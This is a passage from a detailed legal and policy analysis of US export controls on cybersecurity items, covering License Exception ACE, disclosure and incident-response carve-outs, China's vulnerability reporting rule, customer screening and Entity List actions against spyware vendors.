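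The other exception covers any cybersecurity item, but the recipient must be the country's national computer security incident response team. The purpose must be to disclose a vulnerability or to respond to, investigate, or prosecute an incident. In the carmaker case, the American firm could therefore send the artifacts to Israel's national response team.

Before May 2022, the artifact exception was wider than BIS intended. BIS explained in the Federal Register that the October 2021 wording let exporters send digital artifacts to anyone in the eligible countries, and any cybersecurity item to those countries' police and judicial bodies. BIS had meant to allow only exports of digital artifacts to those bodies.

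The error came from treating two conditions as alternatives. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) summarized the original exception as covering artifacts from a favored user's systems "or" transfers to police or judicial bodies. BIS's correction requires both conditions, but Soliman and colleagues still joined them with "or" when explaining the exception three months later. If specialist lawyers can misstate the condition, a small security firm may well do the same.

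### Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries

A "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user" is a US subsidiary, a provider of banking or other financial services, an insurance company, or a civil health or medical institution that treats patients or otherwise practices medicine, including medical research. BIS consulted financial institutions after criticism of its 2015 proposal, which may help explain why the class includes them.

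Favorable treatment matters most in D:1 and D:5 countries, where other private buyers can't use ACE for ordinary purchases. In those countries, the treatment covers only the five intrusion entries. Under ACE, a private hospital in Vietnam can receive a penetration-testing platform but not a system for searching the traffic of a national network, except for disclosure or incident response. The limit makes sense because a hospital has an obvious reason to test its defenses but not to monitor a country's internet traffic.

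BIS omits this limit from the general descriptions of ACE in its FAQs, where it says that the exception authorizes exports of cybersecurity items to all four kinds of recipient in non-embargoed destinations. An exporter of surveillance equipment that relied only on those descriptions could wrongly conclude that it needed no license. Readers could also take "non-embargoed" to exclude D:5, the group labeled as countries under US arms embargo, but BIS explains elsewhere in the FAQs that the excluded destinations are those in E:1 and E:2.

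ACE also excludes every favorable treatment end user from its definition of a government end user. A public hospital can thus qualify as a civil medical institution even though the health ministry that runs it is a government body. Central banks are harder to classify because they are listed among the more sensitive government end users, as currency and monetary authorities, but many also provide banking services. The listing suggests that BIS meant to treat them as governments, but because ACE excludes "any" favorable treatment end user, a central bank could argue otherwise. An exporter would be unwise to rely on that argument without asking BIS.

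### Seven transfers of one platform

Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing platform that falls under 4D004. The company has not published the platform and has no reason to expect misuse, and the platform has no usable encryption functions that would put it under ENC.

Any French ministry can receive the platform under ACE, whether it is responsible for culture or defense, because France is in neither Group D nor Group E. Without ACE, the sale would need a license because the national security control on 4D004 applies to France. That control does not apply to Canada, and BIS lifted it for Australia and the United Kingdom in 2024, according to Nixon Peabody's *BIS Updates Commerce Country Chart* (2024).

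A private bank in Kazakhstan can receive the tool too. Kazakhstan is in Country Groups D:1 and D:3, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), and it was still in Group D in August 2026. The seller would need a license to supply most private firms there, but not the bank, because the bank provides financial services and 4D004 is an intrusion entry.

If the buyer is a Kazakh telecom operator in which the state holds 30 percent of the votes, the company needs a license. The operator counts as a government end user of a Group D country because it is a utility and the state's share is above 25 percent. The exceptions for Israel and Taiwan do not apply, since Kazakhstan is not in A:6. The company would need a license even if intruders were already inside the operator's network, because ACE keeps the restriction on Group D governments during incident response. Some technology exchanged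 for incident response falls outside the control list entries, but the platform is software, so it is still covered.

A seller also needs a license for an ordinary sale to a private consultancy in China. China is in both D:1 and D:5, and consultancies are not a favored class. BIS rejects the argument that a buyer in such a country qualifies just because it wants to build its expertise or improve its security. If the consultancy were responsible for fixing a particular vulnerability, the disclosure provision might cover a transfer for that purpose, but not if the consultancy were acting for the Chinese government.

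On the wording of the rule, the company can send the platform to a state-owned Chinese bank without a license, even though China is about as restricted as a country outside Group E can be. State ownership does not make the bank a government end user, because the 25 percent test does not apply to financial firms and the definition of a government end user excludes favorable treatment end users. The rule therefore treats the bank as a private recipient in a D:1 and D:5 country, and the exception for intrusion items applies.

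BIS's FAQs support the same reading. They list providers of banking and other financial services as eligible without any ownership condition, although they do not mention state-owned banks. The exclusion covers "any" favorable treatment end user, with no exception for those that also serve the state, which weakens the argument that a bank carrying out state policy acts on the government's behalf. That argument would be much stronger if the bank were only obtaining the tool for a security ministry to use.

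A bank that the Chinese state owns outright can receive the platform more easily than a small private consultancy with no government clients. That is hard to defend as a judgment of risk, but it makes more sense if the class is meant to help institutions that need to protect money, patients and records, whoever owns them. Either way, the outcome depends heavily on the bank keeping the platform for itself. BIS warns that the favorable treatment does not apply where an exporter knows or has reason to know that the items may be diverted or misused.

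A Chinese national who works for the company in the United States can see the platform's source code and technical documents. Showing them to her is a deemed export to China, but ACE lifts the D:1 and D:5 restriction for deemed exports to private persons. Giving her only the compiled program to run would not be a deemed export. ACE would not cover the release if she were acting for the Chinese government or if the company had reason to expect unauthorized use. The company would need a license to show the source code and documents to an Iranian colleague, because paragraph (a) excludes deemed exports to nationals of E:1 and E:2 countries.

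If the Chinese employee moved to Shanghai and downloaded the source code there, the company would be making an actual export to a D:1 country and could no longer rely on the deemed export provision. The export might still qualify for ACE, because BIS interprets the exception as covering internal transfers and internal use by a company headquartered in the United States, in any non-embargoed destination.

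Nobody in Iran can receive the platform under ACE. The bar applies to the destination, so it covers a private hospital, a bank, an American company's subsidiary and an engineer trying to repair a flaw. An exporter can still, in principle, apply for a license.

### When a country changes groups

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest recent case of a change in country group altering who may receive items under ACE. Until July 2026, it was in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, so private firms there could receive cybersecurity items under ACE but government bodies could not. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed it from both groups, effective July 10, so its government bodies now get the same treatment under ACE as France's. BIS noted that more of ACE would become available as a result of the removal.

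In the same rule, BIS opened another exception, License Exception STA, only to approved recipients on a list. STA covers many sensitive goods. The approval of the UAE's government agencies does not extend to government-owned corporations or to the agencies' contractors. BIS added no such list for ACE, so leaving Group D opened that exception to the ministries, the state companies and their contractors all at once. A country's good standing on weapons proliferation thus determined how the United States treats its government as a buyer of hacking tools.

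Cyprus's eligibility changed even more. Nixon Peabody explains that D:5 was Cyprus's only Group D listing, and that BIS removed it to match the State Department's suspension of Cyprus's status as a proscribed destination. Before the change, government bodies in Cyprus had only the two A:6 exceptions, and private firms were limited to disclosure and incident response. Afterward, both could use ACE freely. The suspension is temporary, however. The Department of State (2025) extended it from October 1, 2025, through September 30, 2026, so an exporter selling to Cyprus after that date has to confirm that the department has extended it again.

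Some country group changes do not affect who may receive a tool under ACE. When BIS removed Cambodia from D:5, Cambodia stayed in D:1, so its government is still barred and its private firms face the same restriction as before.

A country can gain better treatment under other parts of the EAR without gaining access to ACE, as Syria did in 2025. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Eases Export Control Restrictions for Syria* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that created a new license exception for Syria and widened some existing ones. The rule left Syria on the list of terrorist-supporting countries, and ACE excludes every destination on that list.

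Countries can also be added to Group D. Nicaragua was not in the group at the start of 2024, but by August 2026 it was listed under two of the group's headings. Exporters that could once use ACE to supply its ministries now need a license or another exception.

### Double negatives and a wrong cross-reference

The double negatives that commenters complained about came partly from the layout of the October 2021 rule. In the earlier wording, as copied in PocketLaw's *Section 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the bar on private parties in Country Groups D:1 and D:5 was nested three levels down and followed by "This restriction does not apply to" and another list. The definition of a government end user was in a technical note attached to one of the restrictions.

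In May 2022, BIS moved the definitions into their own paragraph, removed some levels of nesting and turned most of the notes into ordinary text. It expected the simpler order to end the confusion. The order is better, but the rule still defines some permitted recipients through exceptions to restrictions. To learn that a Kazakh bank may receive a platform, a reader must find that ACE does not authorize exports to a non-government end user in a D:1 country, except to a favorable treatment end user. A list of permitted recipients would have been easier to follow, but BIS would have had to make it complete, because any recipient it forgot to list would be excluded. Under the current rule, a recipient that BIS did not think to restrict is permitted.

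The revision also left a wrong cross-reference in paragraph (a), which sets out the scope of ACE. That paragraph makes deemed exports subject to the end-use restrictions "described in paragraph (c)(4)", but in the August 2026 text (c)(4) restricts private parties in D:1 and D:5 countries, and the end-use bar is in (c)(5). A note to the equivalent bar in the encryption exception also cites (c)(4) by mistake. BIS may have written both references for a draft that had one fewer paragraph.

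The mistake probably has little legal effect. Paragraph (c)(5) expressly applies to deemed exports and reexports, so an employer can't avoid it by relying on the faulty reference. But a reader who follows the reference will find a paragraph that exempts deemed exports, and could conclude that showing source code to a foreign employee is permitted even when the employer has reason to expect an unauthorized attack.

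## The carve-outs for vulnerability disclosure and incident response

A researcher who finds a security flaw has to explain it to whoever can fix it, and a company with intruders in its network may need an outside firm's knowledge or tools within hours. The cybersecurity rule allows these exchanges in two provisions. A note to entry 4E001 removes certain technology from the control list when people exchange it to fix a flaw or respond to an incident. License Exception ACE leaves items on the list but lets exporters send them, for the same purposes, to private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries, most of whom could not otherwise receive them. The two provisions use the same definitions but treat governments differently.

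### What counts as disclosure or response

BIS defines both terms in the EAR:

- Vulnerability disclosure is the process of identifying a vulnerability, reporting or communicating it to people or organizations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response is the process of exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people or organizations that have the same responsibility, in order to address the incident.

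Both definitions therefore depend on who receives the information and why. In its FAQs, BIS says recipients who may qualify include network administrators, product developers, incident response teams, standards organizations, and the organizers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Government bodies can qualify too, since neither definition mentions the recipient's ownership.

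A training exercise in which one team attacks a network and another defends it can also qualify if the aim is to find and fix weaknesses or to practice responding to an incident. Teaching a foreign organization to exploit a particular flaw in order to help it conduct offensive operations does not qualify. A penetration tester who discovers how the malware on a client's network was built may be able to tell the client without a license, so that the client can fix the vulnerability.

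### Technology leaves the list, but tools stay on it

Note 1 to 4E001 excludes exchanges for vulnerability disclosure or incident response from 4E001.a and 4E001.c. For hacking tools, those paragraphs cover know-how about attack platforms and about developing intrusion software. Know-how shared for either purpose is normally EAR99, so the exporter does not need ACE. In BIS's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart*, the question about the purpose of such an export comes before the exception's conditions.

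The exclusion is part of the list entry, so it applies whether or not the recipient is a government. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the notice for the interim rule, states that the note "applies regardless of the type of end user", and Soliman and colleagues read it the same way. A second note preserves the authorities' right to check compliance. BIS explained that it could ask for information about items the first note excludes, but did not intend to require extra compliance measures.

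The note does not release software or equipment from control. Attack platforms, surveillance systems and the technology for those systems stay on the list even when a defender urgently needs them. For these items, defenders have to rely on paragraph (c)(4) of ACE in the eCFR, which exempts disclosure and response from the bar on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries. The definitions of disclosure and response are mostly about exchanging information, so they fit a shipment of software awkwardly. BIS nevertheless says in its FAQs that ACE authorizes exports of 4A005 hardware and 4D004 software for both purposes.

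Paragraph (c)(3) also applies the bars on E:1 and E:2 destinations and on Group D governments to disclosure and response. This doesn't cancel the note to 4E001, though it seems to when read alone, because ACE restricts only cybersecurity items, and technology released by the note is no longer a cybersecurity item. BIS placed a reference to the note directly below (c)(3) to make this connection.

The FAQs are less clear. One answer says, without mentioning released technology, that exports to Group D governments require a license even for disclosure or response. This is correct because the question is about cybersecurity items, but a hurried reader could conclude that explaining malware to a Saudi government response team requires a license.

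The table shows the result when an exporter sends something for disclosure or response and no other prohibition applies.

| What the exporter sends | Private recipient in D:1 or D:5 | Group D government | Recipient in E:1 or E:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit | Outside the cyber entries | Outside the cyber entries | Outside the cyber entries |
| Technology described in 4E001.a or 4E001.c | Released by the note | Released by the note | Released by the note |
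| An attack platform | ACE | License, apart from the exceptions for Israel and Taiwan | License |
| A surveillance system or its technology | ACE | License, apart from the exceptions for Israel and Taiwan | License |

Exporters still face limits on who can receive the items in the first two rows. EAR99 items remain subject to embargoes and to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive some or all items under the EAR. A researcher who wants to explain a flaw to an Iranian hospital, for example, must still comply with the embargo.

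The difference between technology and software also matters under the table. A written account of how a platform controls its implants is technology, and the compiled platform is software. Source code is harder to classify, because BIS says that technology may include it and that parts of a testing product's source code could fall under either 4D001 or 4E001. The note applies only to 4E001, so the classification can determine whether an exporter needs a license for a Group D government.

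### Why police need an exception of their own

The exception that lets exporters send "digital artifacts" to police and courts in Israel and Taiwan fills a gap in the note, because police and courts investigate an incident but are not usually responsible for repairing the system.

Suppose an American firm examines a Taipei bank's servers and finds an attacker's notes on how to build an implant. If the notes count as technology under 4E001.c, the firm can give them to people repairing the bank's systems under the incident response carve-out. Giving them to detectives does not meet the definition of vulnerability disclosure or incident response, so the firm needs the artifact exception. It does not need the exception for the implant itself, which is intrusion software and therefore EAR99. In practice, the exception matters mainly for recovered command software and development notes.

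National response teams in other Group D countries have no such exception. An American firm helping a Saudi ministry after a breach can explain to the Saudi national team how the attackers' command software works. But the firm needs a license to send the team a copy of that software from its laboratory in the United States, even though the team may need it to find other infected machines.

### One flaw from the first email to a government responder

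Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in Shenzhen. The company is not on the Entity List, and she has not published anything. She first emails the company a description of the flaw and a list of the affected models. She needs no license, because BIS does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability or the identity of a vulnerable product.

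The company can't reproduce the problem, so she sends a working exploit, which needs no license either. The company's engineers then ask how she got around the router's defenses, so that they can fix the cause rather than just block her exploit. Her explanation is probably technology for developing intrusion software. The note exempts it because the engineers are responsible for the repair and she is helping them with it. If she gave the same explanation to a friend at another Shenzhen company that had no part in the repair, neither the note nor ACE would cover it, and she would need a license.

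Next, the engineers ask for her unpublished program that delivers the exploit and controls a router afterward. The program is a 4D004 item. She can send it under ACE if they need it to resolve the flaw, but not if they want it for general testing.

Finally, the company invites a responder from a state emergency response center to join a call. He is a government end user of a Group D country, as a private consultant acting for the center would be. The researcher can still explain the flaw and her method to either of them, provided he is responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair. She needs a license to give him her program, even though she has already sent it to the company legally. If the person on the call works for an intelligence agency and has no role in the repair, the note does not apply and she needs a license even for the explanation.

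The cyber entries don't cover the exploit, whoever asks for it. Only the EAR's general prohibitions on particular users and uses could bar her from sending it to the intelligence agency.

### The objections and BIS's answers

The note exists because many of the almost 300 comments on the 2015 proposal were about research. According to the Federal Register notice for the final rule, some commenters on the 2021 rule thought the note was still too narrow. One said that researchers share information about vulnerabilities without trying to fix a specific flaw. Another wanted the definitions to cover information that helps prevent incidents and information that is useful but not strictly "necessary". Commenters suggested that BIS confirm in its FAQs that the carve-out covered routine sharing of exploits, or widen the definition of fundamental research to include it.

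BIS did not change the definitions. It answered that much of what the commenters described, such as sharing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products, was not controlled. That is correct, and exploits are not controlled either. But this does not help two researchers who exchange unpublished methods for defeating a sandbox when neither is fixing anything. BIS says in its FAQs that the carve-outs do not apply if the recipient is not responsible for remediation.

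The effect of these narrow definitions depends on where the other researcher works and for whom. ACE permits the exchange without any carve-out if he works at a private firm in Berlin. If he works at a private firm in Hanoi or a government research institute in Riyadh, the American needs a license, unless the work qualifies as fundamental research because they intend to publish it. The definitions therefore matter only for some countries and recipients, but China is one of those countries.

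BIS's guidance on prevention is broader than its regulation. The FAQs state that the carve-outs may cover training meant to prevent malicious incidents, whereas the regulation's definition of incident response refers to addressing "the" incident. An exporter who shares material purely for prevention can cite the FAQs but has less support in the regulation itself.

The other main objection came from Microsoft, which Nextgov's *Why Commerce Went Against Microsoft on Rule to Control Cyber Exploits* (2022) identified from the public comments. Microsoft argued that it could not be sure which participants in routine security work were acting for a government, and that checking them would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters. It asked BIS to remove people acting "on behalf of" a government from the definition of a government end user, or at least to clarify who counted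 as such a person. BIS kept the language to stop governments from using intermediaries, and expected little effect on legitimate work because the license requirement was so limited.

For ordinary disclosure, BIS has the better argument. A company that gives released technology to someone responsible for a repair does not need to know whether that person works for the state. Microsoft's concern is more convincing when a company replies to someone who has reported a flaw. A bounty hunter in China who reports a flaw to Microsoft is not exporting anything from the United States, but Microsoft may be when its engineers reply with technical details. Under the FAQs, the recipient must be responsible for remediation, and the hunter is not. The FAQs also list bug bounty organizers as possible recipients, but not individual hunters. On that reading, a reply detailing how to develop the exploit could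 need a license even if the hunter has no government ties.

An exporter is also likely to be cautious if it can't easily tell what the rule covers. Nextgov described the rule as requiring a license to send "potential cyber exploits" to people associated with governments such as China's, unless the purpose was legitimate security work. But BIS does not control exploits under the cyber entries, and a legitimate purpose does not remove the license requirement for sending an attack platform to a Group D government.

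There is some evidence that restrictions on recipients can reduce the reporting of flaws. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, cites an earlier study by the think tank in which vulnerability reports from firms fell significantly after the United States added them to the Entity List. However, the Entity List is a much broader restriction than the cyber rule, so this does not show that ACE has had the same effect.

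### China's 48-hour reporting rule

ACE treats a private company in China differently from the Chinese state, but since September 1, 2021, Chinese law has required companies to tell the state about the flaws they learn of. China's internet regulator, Ministry of Public Security, and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the rule on July 12 of that year. According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), a vendor's duties begin when it discovers a flaw or someone informs it of one. The Ohio researcher's email would therefore trigger those duties.

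The vendor then has two days to pass the report to MIIT, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Few vendors can write and distribute a patch that quickly, so the ministry will usually learn of a flaw before it is patched. The rule also prohibits researchers from publishing code that shows how to exploit a flaw. They may not publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

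Chinese authorities appear to apply the reporting duty broadly. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not reporting a serious flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging library that others maintained. Cary and Del Rosso infer that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code.

The system is still in force and developing. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the two-day deadline as current law. Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, MIIT's vulnerability platform and a first group of 18 platforms that collect reports from researchers signed a pact on how to collect, assess, handle and publish those reports. The signatories included Vulbox and Butian, which Cary and Del Rosso had found supplying vulnerabilities to a national database.

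Cary and Del Rosso also traced where the mandatory reports go. MIIT must share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response center. CNCERT/CC runs the China National Vulnerability Database, whose partners can see the reports. Those partners include:

- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service
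- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem
- a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to carry out and defend against advanced attacks

This is good evidence that organizations with offensive missions have access to the reports, but not that any of them used a particular report in an attack. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* goes further by saying the information is shared with state-sponsored hackers, although an organization that conducts attacks and has access to the reports has an obvious reason to use them.

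Other evidence supports this. In 2022, Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, and said the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government and often hires contractors for its operations. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the reporting laws, together with hacking competitions, incentives and contractors, probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

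The Ministry of State Security also collects vulnerabilities through its own database, which does not depend on the 48-hour rule. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that supply the database with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. In 2017, Recorded Future found signs that the ministry had delayed publishing critical vulnerabilities from the database so that it could use them in operations. China would therefore have some of its stock of vulnerabilities even without the 2021 rule, which makes it harder to say how much the rule added.

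The fact that private companies supply this database supports BIS's refusal to drop "on behalf of" from the definition. If the ministry obtains vulnerabilities and services from private firms, a rule covering only customers that are formally part of the state would miss many of the relevant ones. It also makes Microsoft's complaint more serious, because an American exporter has no easy way to find out which firms do this work.

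In the Shenzhen case, the router company could legally receive the description and the exploit, and MIIT could have the report two days later. The distinction between private and state recipients does not prevent this, because the cyber entries don't cover either item for any recipient. The released technology is only slightly better protected. If the company passed the researcher's explanation to an agency that wanted it for an attack, the note would no longer apply and the transfer would require a US license, but BIS would be unlikely to learn of a transfer between two offices in China.

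The distinction works better for the researcher's program. The Chinese rule requires companies to report vulnerabilities, but not to hand over the tools they used to study them. The company would need a US license to give the program to MIIT, but it could meet its reporting duty without breaking US law.

It is less clear whether the researcher must consider the Chinese rule. ACE is unavailable if she has "reason to know" that someone will use her program to attack a system without permission, and Soliman and colleagues note that BIS interprets this standard broadly. A general duty to report flaws seems a weak reason to expect misuse of the program. Evidence that the company also supplied the security ministry would be a much stronger reason. BIS revised its FAQs five months after the Chinese rule took effect but did not mention the rule.

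BIS could close part of the gap by requiring a license to disclose flaws to Chinese vendors. Users of their products, including those in the United States, would then wait longer for fixes. The Chinese state would also keep another source of reports, because the 48-hour rule, according to Cary and Del Rosso, applies to companies doing business in China, not only to Chinese ones. If the researcher in Ohio reported a flaw to a California company that sells its products in China, she would not be exporting anything, but the company could still have to notify MIIT within two days.

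## Checking customers, and how the rule has worked in practice

An exporter that uses License Exception ACE decides for itself whether its customer qualifies, so the exception depends on how well the exporter checks. The exporter must find out whether the customer is acting for a government, and whether a government owns enough of the customer for it to count as a government end user. The exporter must also consider whether it has "reason to know" that someone will use the tool on a system without permission.

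The bar on unauthorized use in eCFR depends on what the exporter knows, but the bar on government end users does not mention knowledge. On that wording, if an intelligence agency uses a front company to deceive a seller, the seller has exported without a required license. Its good faith would presumably count in its favor if BIS took up the case.

### What "reason to know" requires

Several commenters on the 2021 rule asked BIS to explain this wording, and BIS answered in the Federal Register that the phrase means the same as "knowledge" elsewhere in the EAR. That definition, which MassPoint quotes, includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids them. An exporter can therefore lose ACE without being certain that the customer will misuse the tool.

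BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*) explains how to apply the standard. The exporter looks for "red flags", unusual circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. If there are none, it can generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it. If there is one, the exporter must ask about it and reconsider the sale in light of the answer. An exporter that still has concerns should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application.

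Suppose a private security consultancy in Riyadh orders a penetration-testing platform and promises to test only networks whose owners have agreed. ACE covers the sale, and the seller may accept the promise. The consultancy then declines the training that customers normally take, avoids questions about how it will use the platform, and asks for installation at an interior ministry building. The first two are on BIS's list of red flags, and the third suggests the firm is buying for the government. The seller has to inquire, and it needs a license if the ministry is the real user.

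The seller also cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing what they want the product for. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. For example, a support engineer might learn from a customer's questions that the customer is attacking a stranger's network. This would not make the original sale unlawful, because ACE depends on what the seller knew at the time of export. But ACE would not cover a later upgrade that the company expected the customer to use in the same way.

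Some commenters wanted guidelines on when an exporter has reason to know of unauthorized surveillance. BIS declined to write guidance for the sector because it considered its general guidance, which includes a list of red flags, sufficient. That is doubtful, because much of the list concerns physical trade, with entries about packaging, shipping routes and a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers. By late 2025 the list had 29 entries, several about chipmaking and none about hacking tools. A mismatch like the bakery's is harder to spot in orders for hacking tools, because almost any organization has a network to test and an abusive customer may order exactly the same platform as an honest one.

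Soliman and colleagues advise exporters to match their checks to the risk, since BIS judges knowledge from the facts and circumstances of each sale. Exporters of hacking tools have few examples of how BIS would judge their knowledge. The most useful are in the FAQs, where BIS suggests asking who will receive training and why, what the trainer will release, and what the recipients will do with it.

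It can also be hard to tell whether a private company is a government end user. HSF Kramer noted that under the interim rule, any private company providing a "governmental function or service" could conceivably count as one. The final rule kept that wording. A company that runs prisons under contract in a Group D country might therefore count, even if the state owns none of its shares.

### How BIS closed the encryption route

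Many commercial penetration-testing platforms already had encryption functions, so their makers would not have had to change them to use the encryption loophole that BIS closed in May 2022.

In the Federal Register notice for the final rule, BIS added the bar on unauthorized use to License Exception ENC for three groups of products:

- "cryptanalytic" items, which defeat encryption or other security mechanisms
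- network penetration tools
- automated tools that analyze network vulnerabilities and respond to them

The bar also covers some related technology, but not encryption products in general, so the seller of an ordinary encrypted messaging program does not face this new condition.

But BIS copied only the end-use bar into ENC, which kept its own recipient rules, so adding encryption can still change which rules apply to a government buyer. Adding encryption does not help a seller whose customer is a defense, intelligence or state security body in Group D, because BIS says neither exception covers such a sale.

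### Ownership at 25 percent and at 50 percent

If the customer is a utility, transport business or munitions firm, the seller also has to apply ACE's 25 percent test for government ownership. BIS later added a separate ownership test for the Entity List in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule. Under that rule, a foreign company faces Entity List restrictions if listed companies own at least 50 percent of it.

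Before the affiliates rule, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm to buy what it could not buy itself. BIS published the affiliates rule on September 30, 2025, but suspended it for a year that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the earlier approach applies for now.

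| | ACE's ownership test | Affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owners that count | Governments and governmental authorities | Companies on the Entity List, listed military end users and certain sanctioned parties |
| Threshold | 25 percent of the votes, or power to appoint most directors | 50 percent ownership |
| Several owners | Unclear whether their stakes add up | Their stakes add up |
| Businesses covered | Utilities, transport businesses and munitions firms | Any foreign company |
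| Effect | The business counts as a government end user | The owners' restrictions extend to the company |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended |

For example, if two companies on the Entity List owned 30 and 25 percent of a software firm, the affiliates rule would cover the firm even though neither company held a majority. ACE's ownership test would not cover it, because neither owner is a government and a software firm is not one of the three kinds of business.

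BIS said the affiliates rule would give exporters an affirmative duty to determine who owned the other parties to a sale, and that BIS could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake would have to determine the size, apply for a license or find another exception. Significant minority stakes and overlapping boards would be red flags. ACE does not state such a duty, but a seller that wrongly assumes a government's stake is below 25 percent can still end up exporting without a required license.

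BIS expected companies to be able to comply because they already apply a 50 percent test under Treasury sanctions, and screening firms sell the necessary ownership data. This experience is less useful for ACE because a service designed to find majority holdings by sanctioned parties may not report that a provincial government owns 30 percent of a port. BIS also acknowledged that accurate ownership data is scarce in some jurisdictions.

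Two older red flags partly make up for the suspension. One applies when a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company, and the other when a new customer requests an item designed for a former customer now listed by BIS. Both require the exporter to inquire further, but they don't make the new customer subject to the listing.

### BIS's forecast of the burden

In the Federal Register notice for the final rule, BIS predicted how many shipments would need a license. For the control list entries that already existed, it used export filings from 2020, which showed 980 shipments worth $39,146,164, or about $40,000 each on average. Of these, 120 worth $1,864,699 went to D:1 or D:5 countries, and none went to Group E.

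BIS assumed that all 120 would need a license. That overstates the number of licenses, because ACE allows some sales to banks, hospitals and other favored users in those countries. But the count also leaves out government customers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, which are in Group D but not in D:1 or D:5. BIS's sample also included 5A004, an entry for cryptanalytic items that ACE does not cover, and omitted 5B001, which ACE covers in part.

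There were no export filings for the new entries 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c, so BIS estimated their shipments from national trade statistics:

1. It started with US exports of telecommunications, computer and information technology services in 2019, which the notice gives as $55,657,000.
2. It took 12.1 percent of this, the share of all exports subject to an EAR license requirement, and got $6,734,497,000.
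3. It assumed an average shipment of $40,000, which implies about 168,000 shipments.
4. It estimated that 0.6 percent of them (1,010) would be eligible for ACE and 0.03 percent (50) would need a license application.

The second step does not work with the printed figure, since 12.1 percent of $55,657,000 is only about $6.7 million. It works with $55.657 billion, so the notice seems to have left off three zeros. The other steps are then correct. More seriously, the notice does not explain the percentages in the last step, which determine the result. BIS also started from exports of services, which it says the EAR do not control.

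BIS expected 170 new applications each year, the sum of the 120 and 50 shipments. At 29.6 minutes each, they would take 84 hours and cost $2,520 at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule's complexity would make compliance more expensive. BIS replied that nobody had supplied supporting data or another estimate, and that it had consulted its technical advisory committees.

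The commenter was right about the total cost of compliance. BIS's estimate comes to about $15 per application and covers only the time spent submitting it. It leaves out classifying the product, investigating the customer and getting legal advice, as well as all exporters who use ACE, because they do not apply for a license. BIS's figures imply about 1,870 ACE shipments a year, made up of 1,010 under the new entries and the 860 others from 2020. One hour of checking per shipment, at BIS's rate of $30 an hour, would cost $56,100, or 22 times the official estimate.

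All of these figures are forecasts based on data from before the rule. Testing them would require the number of license applications for cybersecurity items since March 2022 and BIS's decisions on those applications. Sales under ACE are harder to study because exporters do not have to send BIS a separate report on each one. Export filings identify the exception, but they are better suited to tracking physical equipment than software sent over the internet.

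### Spyware vendors and the Entity List

The spyware trade remained large and international after the rule took effect. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware market. The map cannot measure the rule's effect because it does not show how large the trade would have been without the rule. The rule would also have had limited influence on many of these vendors, because a foreign company generally does not need US permission to sell its own foreign-made code.

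The United States has used the Entity List against some of these vendors. On November 4, 2021, two weeks after publishing the interim cyber rule, BIS added four companies in Israel, Russia and Singapore to the list. According to BIS's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments. HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* describes the later addition of companies in the Intellexa and Cytrox group, in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, for trafficking in cyber exploits.

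These listings restrict sales that ACE's recipient classes would allow. NSO is a private company in Israel, which is outside D:1 and D:5, and the Intellexa and Cytrox companies were in countries outside Group D. Without the listings, an American firm could have sold any of them a hacking platform under ACE unless the firm had reason to expect unauthorized use. An exporter can check the Entity List much more easily than it can predict what a customer will do.

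However, a listing restricts only what a company can buy from the United States. SpyLedger's *Mercenary spyware* (2026) explains that NSO's listing, still in force in June 2026, did not freeze its assets or generally prohibit dealings with it. NSO could still sell spyware it had developed without controlled American items.

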